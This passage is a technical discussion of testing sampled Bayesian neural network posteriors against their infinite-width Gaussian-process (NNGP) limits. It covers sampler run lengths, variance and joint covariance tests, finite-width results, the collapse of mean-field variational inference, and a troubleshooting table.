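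Agreement between chains is necessary but not sufficient for convergence. In the metastable states of deep ReLU networks, blocking gave a clean plateau both before and after the loss suddenly dropped. Starting some chains from prior draws and others from networks already trained by gradient descent is more likely to reveal such states.

Published run lengths, including those in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width* (Yao, Yacoby and colleagues, 2022), give an idea of how much computation the test requires. The paper's results appear below.

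| Study | Networks | Sampler | Run length | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2022 | one hidden layer, 2 to 200 units | NUTS | 4 chains, each with 10,000 warm-up iterations and 40,000 samples | not stated |
| Baglioni and colleagues, 2024 | one hidden layer of erf units | Langevin | 50 million updates | 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0025 for MNIST at T = 0.01 |
| Baglioni and colleagues, 2026 | up to about ten hidden layers | Langevin | about 10 million updates | 0.001 |
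| Baglioni and colleagues, 2026 | up to about ten hidden layers | NUTS | 500 warm-up iterations, then sampling | 0.0001 to 0.001, with trajectories of about 1,000 steps |

The 2024 runs recorded the test loss every ten updates and discarded at least the first 5,000 configurations. The difficult 2026 run used 1,000 examples and a network with four hidden layers of 2,500 units each, and it completed only 8 million updates in 20 hours. For networks with up to about a million weights, independent chains mostly agreed even at individual test inputs. Baglioni and colleagues think widths and training sets of 10,000 or more are feasible at a load near 1.

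### What to compare

Comparing test errors alone is a weak check of the approximation because errors in the mean and the variance can cancel. Suppose the label at a test input is 1, and the NNGP posterior has mean 0.80 and variance 0.04. The expected squared error of a draw is 0.2² + 0.04 = 0.08. A network posterior with mean 0.75 and variance 0.0175 has the same expected error, although its standard deviation is a third smaller.

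A better test measures the difference between the two posterior means at each test input, in units of the NNGP's posterior standard deviation, and then the ratio of the two variances. If the ratio is nearly the same at every input, a rescaled kernel probably explains the difference. If it varies widely, either the kernel has changed shape or the sampler has not converged. A variance estimated from n independent samples has a relative error of about √(2/n), so 5% precision requires 800 samples and 1% requires 20,000.

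Testing the tails requires far more samples. With n independent samples, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about √(24/n). For 100 erf units with pre-activation variance 1, the excess kurtosis under the prior is 0.017, and distinguishing this from zero would take about 330,000 independent samples. A practical test at a single input therefore detects only large departures from a Gaussian shape.

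These departures may be confined to a few inputs. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) compared Gaussian approximations with sampled predictions in networks whose last hidden layer was Bayesian. With 128 units, the total variation distance averaged 0.017 over the test inputs but reached 0.064 at the worst one. In a separate example, the largest errors lay in a gap in the training data. The networks used ReLU and a variational posterior, so these results don't measure the accuracy of the NNGP for erf. They are still a reason to place some test inputs away from the training data and to report the worst case.

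A joint test is both more relevant and more sensitive. Let Σ be the NNGP's posterior covariance matrix for n test inputs, and let f be the vector of a sampled network's outputs minus their average over all samples. If the NNGP is correct,

D = f·Σ^(-1) f

has mean n and variance 2n. If the network's posterior covariance is q times the NNGP's, D has mean qn. With 100 test inputs, 200 independent samples determine q to about 1%, while the variance at a single input would be uncertain by 10%. A variance of D well above 2q²n shows that the outputs vary together in size from sample to sample, even if each looks Gaussian on its own. For smooth kernels Σ is nearly singular, so the calculation should use only its larger eigenvectors.

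### Finite networks against their limits

Yao and colleagues asked when a finite-width Bayesian network predicts better than its infinite-width limit. They drew functions of one variable from Gaussian processes with three kernels: the squared exponential, the arcsine kernel of erf networks and the corresponding kernel of ReLU networks. For each kernel setting they generated 200 data sets, each with 21 training points, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 100 test points between −3 and 3. The training inputs included one point at zero but no others between −1 and 1. They fitted erf and ReLU networks with one hidden layer and several prior variances, and compared their test error and test log-likelihood with those of the matching NNGP.

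When the data came from a process other than the network's limit, finite networks often did better than the NNGP, and the advantage grew with the mismatch. As the networks widened, their performance approached that of the NNGP. Finite networks did better on two real data sets (building energy use and the spatial data set Sic97) but not on a third (Boston housing prices).

When the data were drawn from the network's own Gaussian-process limit, finite networks always predicted worse than the limit. This must be true on average, because no method can beat the process that generated the data in expected squared error or log-likelihood. If a finite network clearly predicts better over many such data sets, the test contains a mistake, so the comparison can also be used to check a sampler.

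Yao and colleagues attribute the advantage to heavier tails. They decomposed functions into cosines of different frequencies and found that narrow networks put more prior probability on large coefficients across the spectrum. Removing the highest frequencies from the network's functions made its predictions worse. This experiment is only indirect evidence, because filtering removes the high-frequency components entirely, not just their heavy tails. A random overall scale would also produce heavier tails at every frequency, so part of the advantage may come from correcting a badly scaled prior, which tuning the readout variance of a Gaussian process could also do.

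In the image experiments described earlier, Baglioni and colleagues also traced most of the finite-width effect to the kernel's scale. They now recommend the rescaled kernel as the baseline for claims about feature learning, because a network can differ greatly from the NNGP even when a change of scale would reproduce everything it learned. The 2022 results are harder to interpret this way because the theory behind the rescaling is doubtful for data with one input dimension.

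### Why a variational approximation is not a valid test

Mean-field variational inference is much faster than sampling, but it ignores the data in wide networks with odd activations, so it represents the finite network's posterior poorly. It chooses independent Gaussians for the weights to maximise the expected log-likelihood minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise and odd activations of bounded slope, the resulting predictions converge to those of the prior as the width grows, whatever the depth.

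1. The weights are independent under the approximation, so the predictive mean is N^(-1/2) Σ E[v_i] E[φ(z_i)], where z_i is the pre-activation of unit i.
2. If z_i has mean zero, E[φ(z_i)] is zero because φ is odd. If z_i has mean m_i, E[φ(z_i)] is at most c|m_i| in size, where c is the largest slope of φ. To move the prediction, the approximation must therefore shift the means of both the readout weights and the input weights or hidden biases.
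3. The KL divergence is at least half the sum of the squared shifts, measured in prior standard deviations. The predictive mean at x is therefore at most cσ_v√V·KL/√N in size, where V is the prior variance of the pre-activation.
4. The best approximation must score at least as well as the prior, whose KL divergence is zero. This limits KL to (‖y‖² + Σ K(x_μ, x_μ))/2T, which does not depend on the width.
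5. The predictive mean therefore vanishes like 1/√N, and a similar argument returns the predictive variance to its prior value. The approximation then fits the data no better than the prior does, so its KL divergence must also go to zero, and the whole predictive distribution returns to the prior.

In the erf example with one target, y = 1 and T = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 7.3, and the variational predictive mean at the training input is at most 8.3/√N. With 1,000 units, this bound is 0.26, while the NNGP posterior mean is 0.82. Using the variational result as the reference would therefore lead us to reject the NNGP at large widths, where it is most accurate. The exact posterior mean does not collapse toward zero in this way because the weights are dependent under the exact posterior.

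In experiments with two observations at −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found predictive means within about 0.01 of zero for networks with more than 1,000 units. With more data, the means approach zero only at larger widths. For P observations, L hidden layers and width N, their bounds guarantee this convergence only when P^(L+1) is much smaller than N. With 100 observations and one hidden layer, the guarantee therefore requires a width far above 10,000.

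For the logistic sigmoid, step 2 fails because the activation has average 1/2 even when its input has mean zero. With σ_v = 1, shifting every readout weight by 2a/√N raises the output by a at every input and adds only 2a² to the KL divergence, whatever the width. The approximation can therefore fit a constant, such as the average label. The activation is odd once 1/2 is subtracted, and Coker and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by treating the constant separately. A wide logistic network fitted in this way predicts roughly the average label everywhere and does not capture how the labels vary with x.

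For ReLU, the average activation depends on the input, and on some constructed data sets the approximation does not return to the prior. Even so, ReLU networks fitted the data less well as they got wider.

A common remedy is to give the data more weight by tempering the likelihood, which for Gaussian noise means multiplying T by a factor below 1. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, from October 2026, works out the consequences for linear networks with one hidden layer, when the factor is t/N^c for constants t and c:

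| Exponent c | Limiting predictive mean | Limiting predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | prior | prior |
| 1/2 | can match the NNGP if t is chosen correctly | prior |
| between 1/2 and 1 | least squares | prior |
| 1 | least squares | can match the NNGP if t is chosen correctly |
| above 1 | least squares | zero |

No choice recovers both the mean and the variance of the NNGP posterior. The proof does not cover erf, but a method that fails for linear networks is a poor way to test nonlinear ones.

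In the linear case, the width at which the collapse is complete also depends on the data. With a single input of mean square 1, 20 examples, a least-squares slope of 1 and no tempering, all the variational means are exactly zero above 400 units if the noise variance is 1, but this is guaranteed only above 40,000 units if the noise variance is 0.1. A variational fit that looks reasonable at an ordinary width may therefore be far from the exact posterior.

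### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior draws do not have covariance K | Wrong factor in the kernel or the weight variances | Correct it before sampling the posterior |
| With P fixed, the difference from the NNGP does not shrink as N grows | Different noise or prior in the two models, or a prior with another limit | Check the loss, the weight decay and how each variance depends on N |
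| The difference shrinks with P fixed but not with P/N fixed | The labels are rescaling the kernel | Compute q and compare again |
| The result changes when the step size is halved | Langevin step-size bias | Extrapolate to zero step size, or use an exact sampler |
| The error bar keeps growing with block length | Slow equilibration, often at low T | Run longer, or switch to NUTS |
| Each chain looks stable, but their predictions differ | Separate or metastable regions | Add chains with different starting points and another sampler |
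| Chains disagree about weights but agree about outputs | Equivalent weight settings | None needed |
| NUTS reports divergences or low acceptance | Step size too large for narrow regions | Reduce ε and lengthen the warm-up |
| Means agree, but all variances differ by the same factor | Wrong overall scale of the prior | Rescale the kernel, or tune the readout variance |
| The variance ratio differs greatly between inputs in converged runs | The kernel has changed shape | Use a theory with a full kernel, or keep the sampled posterior |
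| Predictions of a wide erf or tanh network stay near the prior | Mean-field variational inference | Sample the posterior instead |
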